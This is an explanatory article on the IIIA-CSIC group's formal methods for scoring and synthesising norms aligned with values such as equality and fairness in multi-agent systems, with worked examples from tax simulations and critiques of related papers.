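# Formal value alignment of multi-agent systems at Barcelona's IIIA-CSIC

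## The research group and the assumptions behind its work

Formal value alignment of multi-agent systems is studied at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC), a centre of the Spanish National Research Council near Barcelona. A multi-agent system is a set of agents, software or human, that act in a shared environment, such as the buyers and sellers in an online auction or the riders and drivers on a platform like Uber. The Barcelona researchers write human values such as equality as mathematical functions and use them to compare rules that a system's operator could impose on its agents. They define a rule's alignment with a value as the degree to which the rule leads to states of the world that are preferable according to that value.

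The Barcelona group works on the value alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems whose behaviour agrees with human values. The computer scientist Stuart Russell framed the problem in 2014, when he called for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". The group adopted this aim, though not always the word "provably". In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza, two of the institute's researchers, ask only for "objective" alignment, meaning that there is an observable way to tell how far a system agrees with an explicit list of values. This is a much weaker demand, and it is closer to what the group's methods produce, which is mostly scores from simulations.

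### The people and their papers

Carles Sierra, a research professor, directs the institute. In his *Message from the Director*, he traces it to a small group that began work in 1985 and became a centre of its own in 1994. Nardine Osman is a tenured scientist there and, according to her home page (Osman, 2024), leads a Spanish-funded project on value engineering. Jordi Sabater-Mir also holds a permanent research post. According to the staff list in IIIA-CSIC's *Personal y estudiantes*, Pablo Noriega has an honorary post and Mark d'Inverno of Goldsmiths, University of London, is an adjunct scientist. Nieves Montes, who worked on the automatic search for rules as a doctoral student, is no longer on that list.

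In *Value alignment* (2021), a 2019 workshop paper put online two years later, Sierra, Osman and colleagues defined what it means for a rule to be aligned with a value and tried the definition on a small game. Montes and Sierra then started from a value instead and had a computer search for the rules that serve it best. They used a simulated tax system as the test case, first in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (2021) and at greater length in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022). Montes's thesis, *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (2023), supervised by Sierra and Osman, went on to agents that reason about values for themselves. Through the EU-funded project VALAWAI (Value Awareness in AI), the group has also tried to apply the approach to medicine, social media and robotics.

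### Rules for agents that the host cannot inspect

The operator of an auction site or ride-hailing platform seldom builds the agents that use it. Participants come and go, some are people and some are programs, and they answer to different owners. In *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues assume that participants' decision-making is opaque to the platform and that some participants may be incompetent or malevolent. The operator therefore cannot inspect an agent's code to learn its goals, or rewrite that code.

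This rules out an older approach, which builds values into each software agent's reasoning so that it chooses plans and actions by the values they promote. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that such agents are transparent and easy to explain. But the agents' designers have to encode a lot of information by hand and need full access to each agent's architecture. A host does control the platform's rules, which determine what actions it accepts and what follows from them.

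The group's outlook is older than its interest in values. Researchers at the institute had already spent years on electronic institutions, software platforms that run a collective activity by explicit rules, as an auction house does. Noriega and colleagues now write of "online institutions" and count Uber and Amazon among the commercial examples. They take the idea of institutions as artificial constraints that set the rules of the game from the economist Douglass North. Every action in an online institution is a message through the platform's interface, so the platform can check it against the rules before it takes effect. If a bid breaks the auction rules, the platform rejects it. The institution also keeps one official state, a finite set of observable facts that is the same for every participant and changes only when the platform accepts an action or registers an event. This is very convenient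 for measuring values, because it provides a definite record to score.

Noriega and Plaza say a host can use rules, affordances (what the platform makes possible), the information the platform gives to participants, and institutional agents, which act on the platform's behalf. The group's formal work concentrates on rules, or norms.

Researchers in this field use the word "norm" in different ways. Some mean conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that spread through a population until they dominate, without any authority deciding on them, such as keeping to one side of a corridor. Others mean prescriptions, which are obligations, prohibitions and permissions set by a designer or central authority, such as a speed limit. Montes and Sierra use the word only for prescriptions, and it has the same meaning in the rest of the group's work on alignment.

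In Montes and Sierra's model, the agents have no part in writing the norms. Montes and Sierra present this as a simplification, but it is slightly at odds with the institute's stated principles. IIIA-CSIC's *Ethics and AI* calls for democratic governance of AI, in which people have a say in how their technology behaves. Noriega and colleagues address this at the design stage by requiring a system's owner, builders and users to agree on the values before anyone writes rules to serve them. None of the formulas depends on such an agreement, so someone who consulted nobody could use the same calculation.

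Norms also differ in whether agents can break them. A platform that refuses to ship unpaid orders makes non-payment impossible, and researchers call such a norm "regimented". Drivers, by contrast, can disobey a parking rule, which wardens enforce with fines. Montes and Sierra treat regimentation as the limiting case of ordinary enforcement, in which the probability of detecting a violation is 1. They admit that regimented norms are not typical of real life, though they are often feasible in virtual environments. They assume regimentation in their own running example because breakable norms would require them to model how agents decide whether to obey. Their simulation includes tax evaders, but the designers assign that role at the start, so these agents do not weigh the risk and choose to evade. The model leaves out agents that study the rules and look for a way round them, which are probably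 what a real host would worry about most.

### What the 2019 paper assumes

Sierra and colleagues set out four assumptions before they write any mathematics.

Sierra and colleagues base their concept of a value on the work of the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic human values describes a range of values that recurs across cultures. For Schwartz, values are beliefs about desirable goals. They hold across particular situations, they serve as standards for judging actions and events, and people rank them by importance. Sierra and colleagues presume that each society adopts a finite set of values, orders it, and designs norms to foster behaviour in line with it. Individuals have their own sets, which may differ from society's. In their model, the researchers therefore use a value to judge which of two states of the world is better, and thereby which of two actions is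 better.

Before judging anything against an abstract value, Montes and Sierra translate the value into a goal for the particular setting. Equality in tax policy may mean an effective redistribution of wealth, while between partners at home it may mean an even split of the chores. Only the goal is concrete enough to measure. Schwartz also holds that values ultimately serve biological needs, social coordination and the survival of groups. Montes and Sierra leave this out of the formal model because, they reason, survival is not a concern for software agents.

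The researchers state explicitly that the designer chooses the goal. Agents in the model do not work out what equality means in their own setting. The psychology therefore supports less of the method than the citations might suggest. Schwartz's research is evidence that people hold values and use them as standards, but it does not establish whether equality in a tax system means equal incomes, equal wealth or an equal rate of tax. The designer must decide that, and a different choice can favour a different set of norms.

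The group's most important assumption is consequentialism, the view that actions serve or harm a value only through their outcomes. Marc Serramia and colleagues, who also have ties to the institute, take a different approach in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020). They look for the best set of norms given a statement of which values each norm supports. Montes and Sierra object that this statement is used without further justification. They call the approach implicitly deontological, meaning that it treats the link between a norm and a value as given and independent of results. They hold that finding out whether a norm supports equality requires experiments. Serramia, Rodríguez Soto and colleagues concede part of the point in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023), where they write that researchers often use functions scoring how far a norm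 promotes a value but typically neglect to formalise them. They single out the 2019 model as an exception.

A drawback of consequentialism is that it judges only states of the world. A lie or broken promise that changes no recorded fact therefore makes no difference, unless the designer has included lies and promises in the record. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the view eventually commits them to commensurable values, which can be weighed against each other on a common scale. Many people would deny that privacy and security can be weighed this way. Sierra and colleagues leave open which method of weighing to use, though their view requires one.

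The paper assumes that norms exist to encourage desired behaviour and discourage undesired behaviour, and that they do so by changing the consequences of actions through rewards and penalties. It places all of this inside a regulated online space of the kind described above, which the authors call a "socio-cognitive technical system". The state of the world there is unique and known, and only admissible events and rule-abiding actions can change it. Noriega and Plaza acknowledge that these conditions do not hold for every AI system, but maintain that they hold for a growing class of real ones. A delivery robot on a pavement falls outside that class because much of what happens around it does not pass through any interface.

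### States, actions and transitions

To put these assumptions in a form a computer can handle, Sierra and colleagues describe the world as a labelled transition system (*S*, *A*, *T*), a standard device in computer science. *S* is a set of states, each a possible condition of the world. *A* is a set of actions. *T* is a set of transitions, each a triple (*s*, *a*, *s′*) meaning that action *a*, performed in state *s*, leads to state *s′*. One can draw the states as dots and the transitions as arrows between them, each labelled with its action. A path is a chain of arrows, each starting where the previous one ended, and represents one possible course of events.

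A norm is a logical formula that specifies when agents may or may not perform an action and what holds afterwards, so it can remove a transition between states or change the state it leads to. The paper's example is a 20% income tax. Without the tax, the action "salary received" takes a worker with *x* euros in the bank to a state with *x* + salary. With the tax, the same action leads to a state with *x* + 0.8 × salary. A worker with 1,000 euros in the bank and a salary of 2,000 therefore ends up with 3,000 euros without the tax and 2,600 with it. Sierra and colleagues call the altered system a normative world. The tax is aligned with a value if the paths through this world tend to lead to states that rank higher under that value.

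The example is deliberately simple. The tax is perfectly enforced, since no arrow leads to the full 3,000 euros any more. If people could evade the tax, the same state would need at least one more arrow, for those who got away with it. The state also records only one person's money, not where the missing 400 euros went, so nobody could judge from it whether the tax made the world more equal. They could if the state also included a poorer neighbour who received the 400 euros.

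Sierra and colleagues use equality between men and women to illustrate that the function for a value should depend only on relevant properties. The function for equality should depend on whether men and women earn the same and have equal parental leave, but not on whether engineers earn between 40,000 and 50,000 euros. Somebody has to decide which properties are relevant, and every later calculation will leave out any harm that those properties don't cover.

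### Value awareness

The formal model covers one part of a larger plan. In *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, Osman (2025) sets the goal of "value awareness", which she defines as an AI system's ability to identify and understand a human's value system, abide by it, and explain its own and others' behaviour in terms of it. A value system here means the values a person or group holds and their relative importance.

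For Osman, understanding a value system means having a formal representation of it. She complains that AI researchers usually specify a value by a label such as "fairness" without defining it. Even a researcher who wants a precise definition has to choose one, since economists have many formulas for income inequality alone, including the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index. Osman therefore wants systems to learn which formula fits the people concerned, either by asking them questions or by observing what they do. Where those people disagree, the system should either combine their value systems into a collective one or help them reach one through argument and negotiation. Designers would then have less control over what a value means than they had under Montes and Sierra's approach, which left that choice entirely to them.

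The work on norms belongs to the part of the plan about abiding by values, as does research on how single agents make decisions. Explanation is the least advanced part of the plan, and Osman describes research on it as underdeveloped. She also wants the work to benefit people. For example, a doctor or firefighter could use such a system to see which values a possible action would promote before taking it.

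Osman notes that researchers who study the alignment of an individual agent tend to look at how it decides, while those who study a multi-agent system look at its norms. To align a large language model, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers suit human raters or a set of written principles. This requires control of the model, and nobody can read the resulting numbers as a list of rules. A designer of norms leaves the agents as they are and changes the consequences of their actions. This works on agents from any maker and produces a rule that anyone can read and dispute, but it does not improve the agents. Sierra and colleagues expect participants to keep acting from their own, possibly different, values while they comply with the norms, so a trading program that deals fairly on one platform because of the fines there may behave quite differently on the next.

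## How the alignment of a norm with a value is measured

Sierra and colleagues score a norm by looking at every step a system can take while the norm is in force and judging whether the step leads to a better or a worse state. The norm's score is the average over all those steps. Montes and Sierra later adopted a simpler calculation that uses only the system's final state. The two calculations rank norms identically when used with the main equality formula of the 2019 paper.

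### The 2019 definition

The basic quantity is the preference Prf(*s*, *s′*), a number from -1 to 1 that measures how much one agent prefers state *s′* to state *s* when judging by one value alone. It is positive if *s′* is better, negative if it is worse, and 0 if the two are equally good. Two people who both care about equality can score the same change differently, so a norm's alignment is always relative to somebody's preferences.

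Most systems have many users and more than one value to serve, so someone has to combine these numbers. They can combine each person's scores across values and then combine the people, or combine the people's scores for each value and then combine the values. Sierra and colleagues point out that the order can matter. It makes no difference when both steps use plain averages, but it can with other rules. Suppose a change scores 0.8 for security and -0.4 for privacy with Ana, and -0.4 for security and 0.8 for privacy with Ben. Neither accepts a loss on one value in exchange for a gain on the other, so the rule for combining values is to take the lower score. The rule for combining people is to take the average. Combining values first gives -0.4 for each person, so the group rejects the change with a score of -0.4. Combining people first gives 0.2 for each value, so the group approves it with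 a score of 0.2.

The degree of alignment of a norm *n* with a value *v* is the average preference over all transitions of all paths that are possible under the norm:

Algn(*n*, *v*) = (sum of Prf over every transition of every path) ÷ (total number of transitions in those paths)

Suppose a norm allows only two paths. One has a single step with a preference of 0.6, and the other has three steps with preferences of 0.2, 0 and -0.4. The preferences add up to 0.4 over four steps, so the degree of alignment is 0.1. A norm is aligned with the value if this number is positive and misaligned if it is negative. Two norms can be compared by subtracting one's degree of alignment from the other's.

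There are usually too many paths to list. Two players with two moves each can produce four outcomes in a round, so there are more than a million possible ten-round games. Sierra and colleagues therefore draw a random sample of *x* paths, each of length *l*, and divide the sum of the preferences by *x* × *l*.

### A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

They tried the definition on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. The players repeat the game, and the state of the world is the pair (*x*, *y*) of gains they have accumulated. The paper compares three norms. One imposes no tax. A stepped tax takes nothing from a payoff of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a payoff of 6 and takes 5 from a payoff of 9. A flat tax takes one third of every payoff. The players keep these amounts:

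| Moves in the round | No tax | Stepped tax | One-third tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
| One cooperates, the other defects | 0 and 9 | 0 and 4 | 0 and 6 |
| Both defect | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |

Neither player receives the tax money, so the taxes redistribute nothing.

The paper offers four formulas for a preference about equality, three of which bring in the player's own gain. The remaining one depends on equality alone:

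Prf(*s*, *s′*) = |*x* − *y*| / max(*x*, *y*) − |*x′* − *y′*| / max(*x′*, *y′*)

Each fraction divides the gap between the players' gains by the richer player's gains. It is 0 when their gains are equal and 1 when one player has everything. The preference is positive when the gap shrinks.

Suppose both players cooperate in a round and have 6 each without tax, 3 each under the stepped tax and 4 each under the one-third tax. In the next round one defects while the other cooperates, so the gains become (6, 15), (3, 7) and (4, 10). The players were level before, so the preference is minus the new gap, which is -9/15 = -0.60 without tax, -4/7 = -0.57 under the stepped tax and -6/10 = -0.60 under the one-third tax. The one-third tax gives the same result as no tax because it shrinks both players' gains by the same proportion. The stepped tax does slightly better because it takes more than half of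 the largest payoff.

Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds. When one player always cooperated or always defected and the other chose at random, the stepped tax ranked first under the equality formula and the other two norms tied. When both players chose at random, all three norms tied. Sierra and colleagues explain this tie by saying that random play leads to an egalitarian society, which none of the norms makes less equal. Random play produces equality only on average, however. If the players start with equal gains, about 82% of ten-round random games leave one of them ahead. The tie therefore probably means that the norms' scores differed only slightly, but the paper gives only rankings, not the scores or the margin that counts as a tie. It also does not state the players' starting gains, and the formula is undefined when both have nothing.

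The stepped tax, the top-ranked norm, removes the reward for mutual cooperation. Under the tax, players end up with 3 each whether they both cooperate or both defect, whereas without it they earn twice as much by both cooperating. The equality score doesn't reflect this loss, because the players have equal amounts in either case and the formula treats the two outcomes as equally good. A designer who also cared about prosperity would have to add it as a second value and decide how to weigh it against equality.

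### Scoring only the final state

In their 2022 paper, Montes and Sierra no longer compare pairs of states. They describe a value by a semantics function *f*, which gives each state a score from -1, for a state that strongly opposes the value, to 1, for one that strongly promotes it. The alignment of a normative system *N*, a set of norms with all its adjustable numbers fixed, is the expected score of the final state:

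Algn(*N*, *v*) = E[*f*(final state under *N*)]

To estimate this, they simulate many runs of a fixed length and average the scores of the final states.

Montes and Sierra's simulated tax system has one semantics function for equality and another for fairness. The equality score is 1 − 2 × Gini, where the Gini index of inequality runs from 0 to 1. Fairness means that tax evaders should end up poor, and its score is 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest fifth) − 1. For a joint score, they multiply the two and make the result negative when both scores are negative. They call this a demanding rule, since the product is high only if both scores are high. But when one score is negative and the other positive, raising the positive one lowers the norms' joint score. For example, if fairness stays at -0.5 and equality rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the joint score falls from -0.10 to -0.40.

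Simple algebra connects the 2019 and 2022 definitions. The equality formula in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the old gap minus the new gap, so when these differences are added along a path, the intermediate gaps cancel and only the starting gap minus the final gap remains. In the stepped tax example, gains go from (3, 3) to (3, 7), and if both players defect in the following round, they reach (6, 10). The two preferences are -0.57 and 0.17, which add up to -0.40, or minus the final gap of 4/10.

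More generally, suppose a preference is a positive constant *c* times the difference *f*(*s′*) − *f*(*s*). For paths of length *l*, the 2019 score is then

Algn(*n*, *v*) = *c* × (E[*f*(final state)] − *f*(starting state)) ÷ *l*

The constant, the starting state and the length are the same for every norm being compared. If both definitions also give the paths the same probabilities, the norm with the best expected final state ranks first under either one, even though the 2019 formula includes every step.

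The 2019 score measures improvement, while the 2022 score measures how good the final state is. If the players start a game equal, no norm can score above 0 for equality on the 2019 measure, even one that keeps them equal throughout. The 2022 measure would give that norm a 1.

Both calculations can miss hardship along the way, since a society that has nine bad years and recovers in the tenth scores as well as one that did well throughout. Montes and Sierra mention the option of scoring every state visited and taking the average or the minimum. They had in effect used the average two years earlier. *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020) defines the preference for equality by the new state alone, as 1 − 2|*x′* − *y′*|/(*x′* + *y′*), so intermediate states still count toward the average. For example, two untaxed games can both end at (9, 9) after two rounds.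 If the players cooperate and then both defect, they are level throughout and the average is 1. If they take turns exploiting each other, the first round scores −1 and the second scores 1, for an average of 0.

Montes and Sierra wrote the 2020 paper mainly to study what happens when the agents themselves pursue values. An alignment equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its alignment by changing only its own strategy. This is the Nash equilibrium of game theory with alignment in place of payoff. In one experiment, both players cooperated at random with fixed probabilities. When both cared about equality, every pair of equal probabilities was an equilibrium, so constant defection was as stable as constant cooperation. When one cared about equality and the other about personal gain, both ended up always defecting, because the egalitarian could keep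 their payoffs equal only by copying the other. Cooperation did emerge when the egalitarian could react to the other player's last move, as in tit-for-tat. They drew these results from simulations and did not establish when an equilibrium exists. They also imposed no taxes or fines, so the paper does not show which norms would move selfish players to a better equilibrium.

### Values as taxonomies

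All these calculations start from a formula that somebody has already chosen. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d’Inverno (2024) show how to write down the link between an abstract value and something a computer can check. They represent the value as a taxonomy in which general concepts branch into more specific ones. The branches end in properties, such as "tasks are evenly spread among the volunteers", though some may stay abstract until somebody supplies a property. Each concept and property can be given a number for its importance, from -1 to 1 in their examples. A concept's importance must agree with that of its branches, and Osman and d’Inverno suggest taking the average.

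Their example comes from uHelp, an app developed at the institute through which people find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they wanted to keep out people who asked for help but never offered it. That definition did not suit a community that supported older people, because most of them needed help and were not expected to volunteer. This community understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among its volunteers. The taxonomy has a branch for each meaning, and a community can ignore a branch by setting its importance to 0.

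In one small tree, "fairness" branches into "balanced give and take" and "balanced division of labour". The property under give and take is that requests for help are in proportion to offers, and it has an importance of 1. The property under division of labour is that tasks are evenly spread, with an importance of 0.5. Averaging gives fairness itself an importance of 0.75. Suppose the community's behaviour satisfies the give-and-take property to degree 0.5 and the division-of-labour property to degree 0.9. Osman and d’Inverno multiply each degree by its importance, add the results and divide by the number of properties:

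(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.475

They call this a weighted average, but a weighted average normally divides by the total of the weights, here 1.5, which would give 0.63. Under their formula, a community that satisfied both properties completely would score only 0.75. Adding a third property with an importance of 0.1, also completely satisfied, would lower the original score from 0.475 to 0.35. Scores from different taxonomies are therefore hard to compare. The definition of balanced give and take also contains an error. It is meant to discourage people from asking for more than they offer, but the printed formula requires requests divided by offers to exceed 1, which rewards them for doing so. The error does not affect the worked figure, because the 0.5 used there is assumed.

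### Likelihoods and common scales

The 2019 definition gives every transition the same weight, as if all were equally likely. Sierra and colleagues admit that this is false, because norms make some states easier to reach and agents do not choose at random. The assumption also fits poorly with a theory in which norms work by changing incentives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if all four outcomes are equally likely in the round after mutual cooperation, the average preference for equality is -0.30 without tax and -0.29 under the stepped tax. But suppose untaxed players each cooperate nine times in ten, while players under the stepped tax, who gain nothing from mutual cooperation, choose at random. Then only 18% of untaxed rounds are unequal, and the untaxed average improves to -0.11, which is better than the stepped tax's. If the stepped tax instead led everyone to defect, its average would be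 0 and it would again rank higher.

The 2022 definition removes this assumption, because an expected value gives more weight to more likely paths. But the probabilities must come from a model of the agents, and the host of an open platform cannot inspect the agents. The host could use records of past behaviour, though these show how agents behaved under the old rules.

*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023), a later paper from Oxford, also uses equal weights. Barez and Torr call their formalism novel in the abstract and say in the introduction that it builds on Sierra and colleagues. Most of it restates the 2019 definitions, including the 20% income tax and some of the original wording. The 2019 paper uses labelled transition systems, which have no probabilities, but Barez and Torr describe it as using Markov decision processes, a standard model in which each action leads to new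 states with known probabilities. Their own alignment formula has no probabilities either. Their one substantive change is to average within each path before averaging across paths, so that a short path counts as much as a long one. For the two paths, one with a single preference of 0.6 and the other with preferences of 0.2, 0 and -0.4, this gives 0.27 instead of 0.1. In their driving example, a rule to drive slowly scores 0 for safety because the car starts safe and stays safe, while a rule to drive fast when safe scores about -0.22. They acknowledge that the formalism has not been validated empirically.

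A harder problem is that different values may not share a scale. Montes and Sierra keep every semantics function between -1 and 1 to make values easier to compare, but the same limits do not make the units equal. In their tax system, an equality score of 0.5 means a Gini index of 0.25, while a fairness score of 0.5 means that three quarters of the evaders are in the poorest fifth. The joint score treats these as interchangeable, although there is no mathematical reason why they should be equally good.

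*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. A standard technical response is to keep every option that no other option beats on all values. The paper points out that the system must still pick one of these options when it acts, and that a principled choice again requires weighting the values. The host of a platform, for example, can impose only one tax code at a time. Asking people to choose does not solve this problem either. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that preference data cannot reveal what people value when they have no preference between the options. The taxonomy has the same problem, because its importance numbers are themselves weights on a common scale.

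### Whether a preference can represent a value

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to representing values as preferences. They do not discuss the Barcelona work, but their objection is relevant to it because Sierra and colleagues define values as preferences over states.

One of their complaints is that preferences mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. A person who scrolls for hours, for example, appears to prefer scrolling. This is a serious problem for systems that learn from clicks, but much less so for the 2019 model, in which a designer writes a separate formula for each value and ties it to chosen facts. (Barez and Torr call their version a "revealed preference", although it isn't inferred from anyone's choices.) The problem would return if a system learned the formulas from behaviour, as Osman hopes future systems will.

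Edelman and colleagues also object that a preference ordering contains no reasons. It can rank honesty above flattery but cannot easily represent that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. The objection holds for the equality formula, which ranks outcomes higher when the gap between the players is smaller but doesn't include why the gap is bad, so it offers no guidance when the rules or the players change. The taxonomy supplies part of what is missing by recording which meaning of fairness a community uses, so people can examine that choice and argue about it. But an arrow from "fairness" to "balanced give and take" means only that one concept is more specific than the other. The diagram omits the single mothers' reason for choosing that meaning, which the paper gives in its text: they wanted to keep out people who only take.

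Their remaining complaint is about social meaning. Applause shows appreciation, and a theory that explains it by the private benefit to the person clapping misses the point. A record of gains is similarly limited, because it cannot distinguish a gift from a bribe of the same size. The taxonomy could do better, since Osman and d'Inverno allow properties for judging actions as well as outcomes, such as a rule that lying is never acceptable. Such a rule would also cover a lie that changes no recorded fact, which the 2019 model ignores. Their worked examples include no such property, and a platform could apply the rule only if it could recognise a lie.

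Osman and d'Inverno do not settle how a group should agree on its taxonomy, but they suggest voting, negotiation or an elected board, depending on the setting. They expect engineers to write the properties once the people concerned have agreed on the concepts. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise separates the functions that give values their meaning from the importance each agent attaches to them. Edelman and colleagues want more structured representations, which they call "thick" models of value, but concede that these are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

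## How norms are generated to serve chosen values

A designer can use an alignment score to compare two existing tax codes. Montes and Sierra use the same score to generate a tax code, a process researchers call norm synthesis. The designer chooses the kinds of rules but leaves the numbers in them open, and a computer searches for the numbers that best serve a chosen value.

### A tax code with twelve open numbers

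The designer lists the variables that describe the state of the system, writes norms with adjustable numbers, supplies a semantics function for each value and then runs the search. Montes and Sierra demonstrate this on a simulated society of 200 agents, each of which starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. At every step the program ranks the agents by wealth and splits them into five groups of 40. The agents pay tax into a common fund, except for ten evaders, who always try to avoid paying. The fund grows by 5% and goes back to the agents, evaders included. Four norms govern the process:

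- "Collect" sets a tax rate for each group, as a share of its members' current wealth.
- "Redistribute" sets each group's share of the fund, which its members split equally.
- "Catch" sets the probability of detecting an evader at each step, up to a limit of 50%.
- "Fine" sets what a detected evader pays on top of the evaded tax.

The search uses a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on breeding. It starts with 100 random tax codes and tests each one by simulating 500 histories of ten steps and averaging the scores of the final states. To make a new code, it draws two codes at random, keeps the better one as a parent, and picks a second parent the same way. It then mixes the parents' numbers, so that each number in the new code lies between theirs or slightly outside that range. The five best old codes replace the five worst new ones, so the best codes are not lost. Each generation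 takes 50,000 simulated histories. The method's advantage is that it needs only the scores, not a formula for how a score changes with the tax rates.

The search stops when a code scores above 0.9, after 50 generations without improvement, or after 500 generations in total. It produced the first three codes below. The last column comes from another search, which maximised the lower of the two values' scores.

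| | Equality | Fairness | Both combined | Highest lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
| Shares of the fund (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
| Catch and fine (%) | 44 and 61 | 45 and 56 | 31 and 77 | 45 and 85 |
| Equality score | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
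| Fairness score | -0.28 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Joint score | -0.26 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The search doesn't prove that these codes are optimal, although Montes and Sierra call them that. For equality and fairness, it stopped once it found a code above 0.9. The other two searches never reached 0.9, so they ended when they ran out of generations or stopped improving, and a better code may exist.

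The equality code works mainly by taxing everyone at broadly similar rates and sharing the money fairly evenly. If the average members of the five groups start with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and evaders are excluded, the poorest has 23 after one step and the richest has 76. Ten such steps lower the Gini index from about 0.33 to 0.025. An undetected evader with 90, however, keeps all of it, still receives a share of the fund and ends the step with about 100. In the sample run that Montes and Sierra plot, most evaders become the richest members of society. The average is less extreme, since a fairness score of -0.28 means that 36% of evaders finish in the poorest fifth. That is a bad result for fairness, but better than the 20% expected with no taxes.

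Under the fairness code, about 96% of evaders finish in the poorest fifth. This group pays almost no tax and gets almost nothing from the fund, so agents who fall into it have no way out, whether or not they evade. The group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 members are honest taxpayers. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that the code impoverishes many law-abiding agents, most of whom end up in the lower half of the wealth range. The semantics function for fairness counts only evaders, so this harm doesn't lower the code's fairness score.

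### Which norms earn the credit

A good score for a whole tax code doesn't show which of its norms matter. To find out, Montes and Sierra borrow the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the norms to an unregulated society one at a time. A norm's Shapley value is the change in alignment when it joins, averaged over every possible order:

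φ(*n*) = average over all orders of [Algn(earlier norms and *n*) − Algn(earlier norms)]

The order matters because norms depend on one another. For example, a fine has no effect if nobody is caught. If catching evaders and fining them each achieved nothing alone but together added 0.6, each norm would receive 0.3.

To remove a norm, Montes and Sierra reset its numbers to a baseline, which must leave the society exactly as it began. The baseline sets all taxes, detection and fines to 0 and gives each group an equal share of the empty fund. It scores 0.34 for equality and -0.59 for fairness. The Shapley values add up to a code's improvement over these scores. Of the 0.61 gained in equality, tax collection accounts for 0.50, detection for 0.07, redistribution for 0.03 and fines for 0.01. Of the 1.52 gained in fairness, detection accounts for 0.46, redistribution for 0.45, fines for 0.42 and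 tax collection for 0.19.

The equality code appears to narrow the wealth distribution mostly when the fund pays out, although Montes and Sierra conclude that it does so when it collects taxes. For the five average members, the Gini index is 0.32 before the tax, 0.31 after it and 0.21 after the payout. Redistribution is credited with only 0.03 because the baseline already shares the fund equally, so "removing" the norm hardly changes anything. The baseline is required to leave society unchanged, but any way of splitting an empty fund does that. A baseline that gave the whole fund to the richest group would also qualify, and redistribution would then get far more credit. A designer who dropped redistribution because of its low score would be making a serious mistake.

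The published figures for the combined code are slightly inconsistent. Its Shapley values add up to 0.83, but the stated gain is 0.88. The product of its separate scores, 0.71 and 0.88, is 0.62, but the stated joint score is 0.66. For the other three codes, the product and the joint score agree to within about 0.01, so the combined code's true joint score may be slightly lower than the published one.

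### Serving several values at once

Montes and Sierra define a code's compatibility as its lowest score on any of the chosen values. The equality code has a compatibility of -0.28, the fairness code 0.60 and the combined code 0.71. Searching directly for the highest compatibility produces a code that reaches only 0.74. This code scores 0.03 higher than the combined code on equality but 0.14 lower on fairness, which is a poor trade unless the designer cares only about the lowest score. It also splits the population into a richer and a poorer cluster, with the evaders in the poorer one. Few people would consider a society with two separate classes equal, but the Gini index stays low because both clusters are narrow.

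*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) treats the values separately instead of merging them into one number. Its search keeps a tax code unless another code does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. Simulated citizens then vote on which of the remaining codes to adopt. In the larger of the paper's two experiments, the government wants equality and four of the wealth groups each have a value of their own. For example, the middle group wants fairness and the poorest group wants to pay little tax.

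When equality and fairness are the only values, the chosen code scores 0.86 and 0.80, which Riad and colleagues report as an improvement on Montes and Sierra. The results aren't directly comparable, because Riad and colleagues' code catches 92% of evaders, although they state the same 50% limit as Montes and Sierra, and its shares of the fund add up to 276%. They may have rescaled the shares before using them, but they don't mention it. The vote is also flawed, because each citizen picks a norm at random and votes for the code in which that norm's number is highest. A citizen who picks taxation therefore votes for the highest tax on their own group. This may be why the poorest group ended up with a tax rate of 71% in the experiment with five values.

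### Selecting norms by a stated link to values

All these searches need a simulation of the society, which a designer may not have. Serramia and colleagues don't need one, because their designer states which values each candidate norm supports. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* uses the example of an airport border. One norm lets everyone cross freely and supports free movement. Others require a passport, a security check or a customs form, and support safety. Their program excludes sets of norms that contradict or duplicate one another and ranks the rest by the values they support. If the designer puts free movement first, the program selects the open border.

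An earlier version of the method gave each norm a numerical score and added up the scores. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar explain that they came to distrust this approach because the designer has to invent the numbers and many "mediocre" norms can outweigh a good one. For example, five minor norms worth 0.25 each would beat a norm worth 1 that supports the most important value. Their qualitative method ranks norms by the most important value first and uses lower values only to break ties, so no number of minor norms can win in this way. The drawback is that a norm that supports the top value only slightly still beats one that strongly supports the value below it, unless the designer distinguishes degrees of support.

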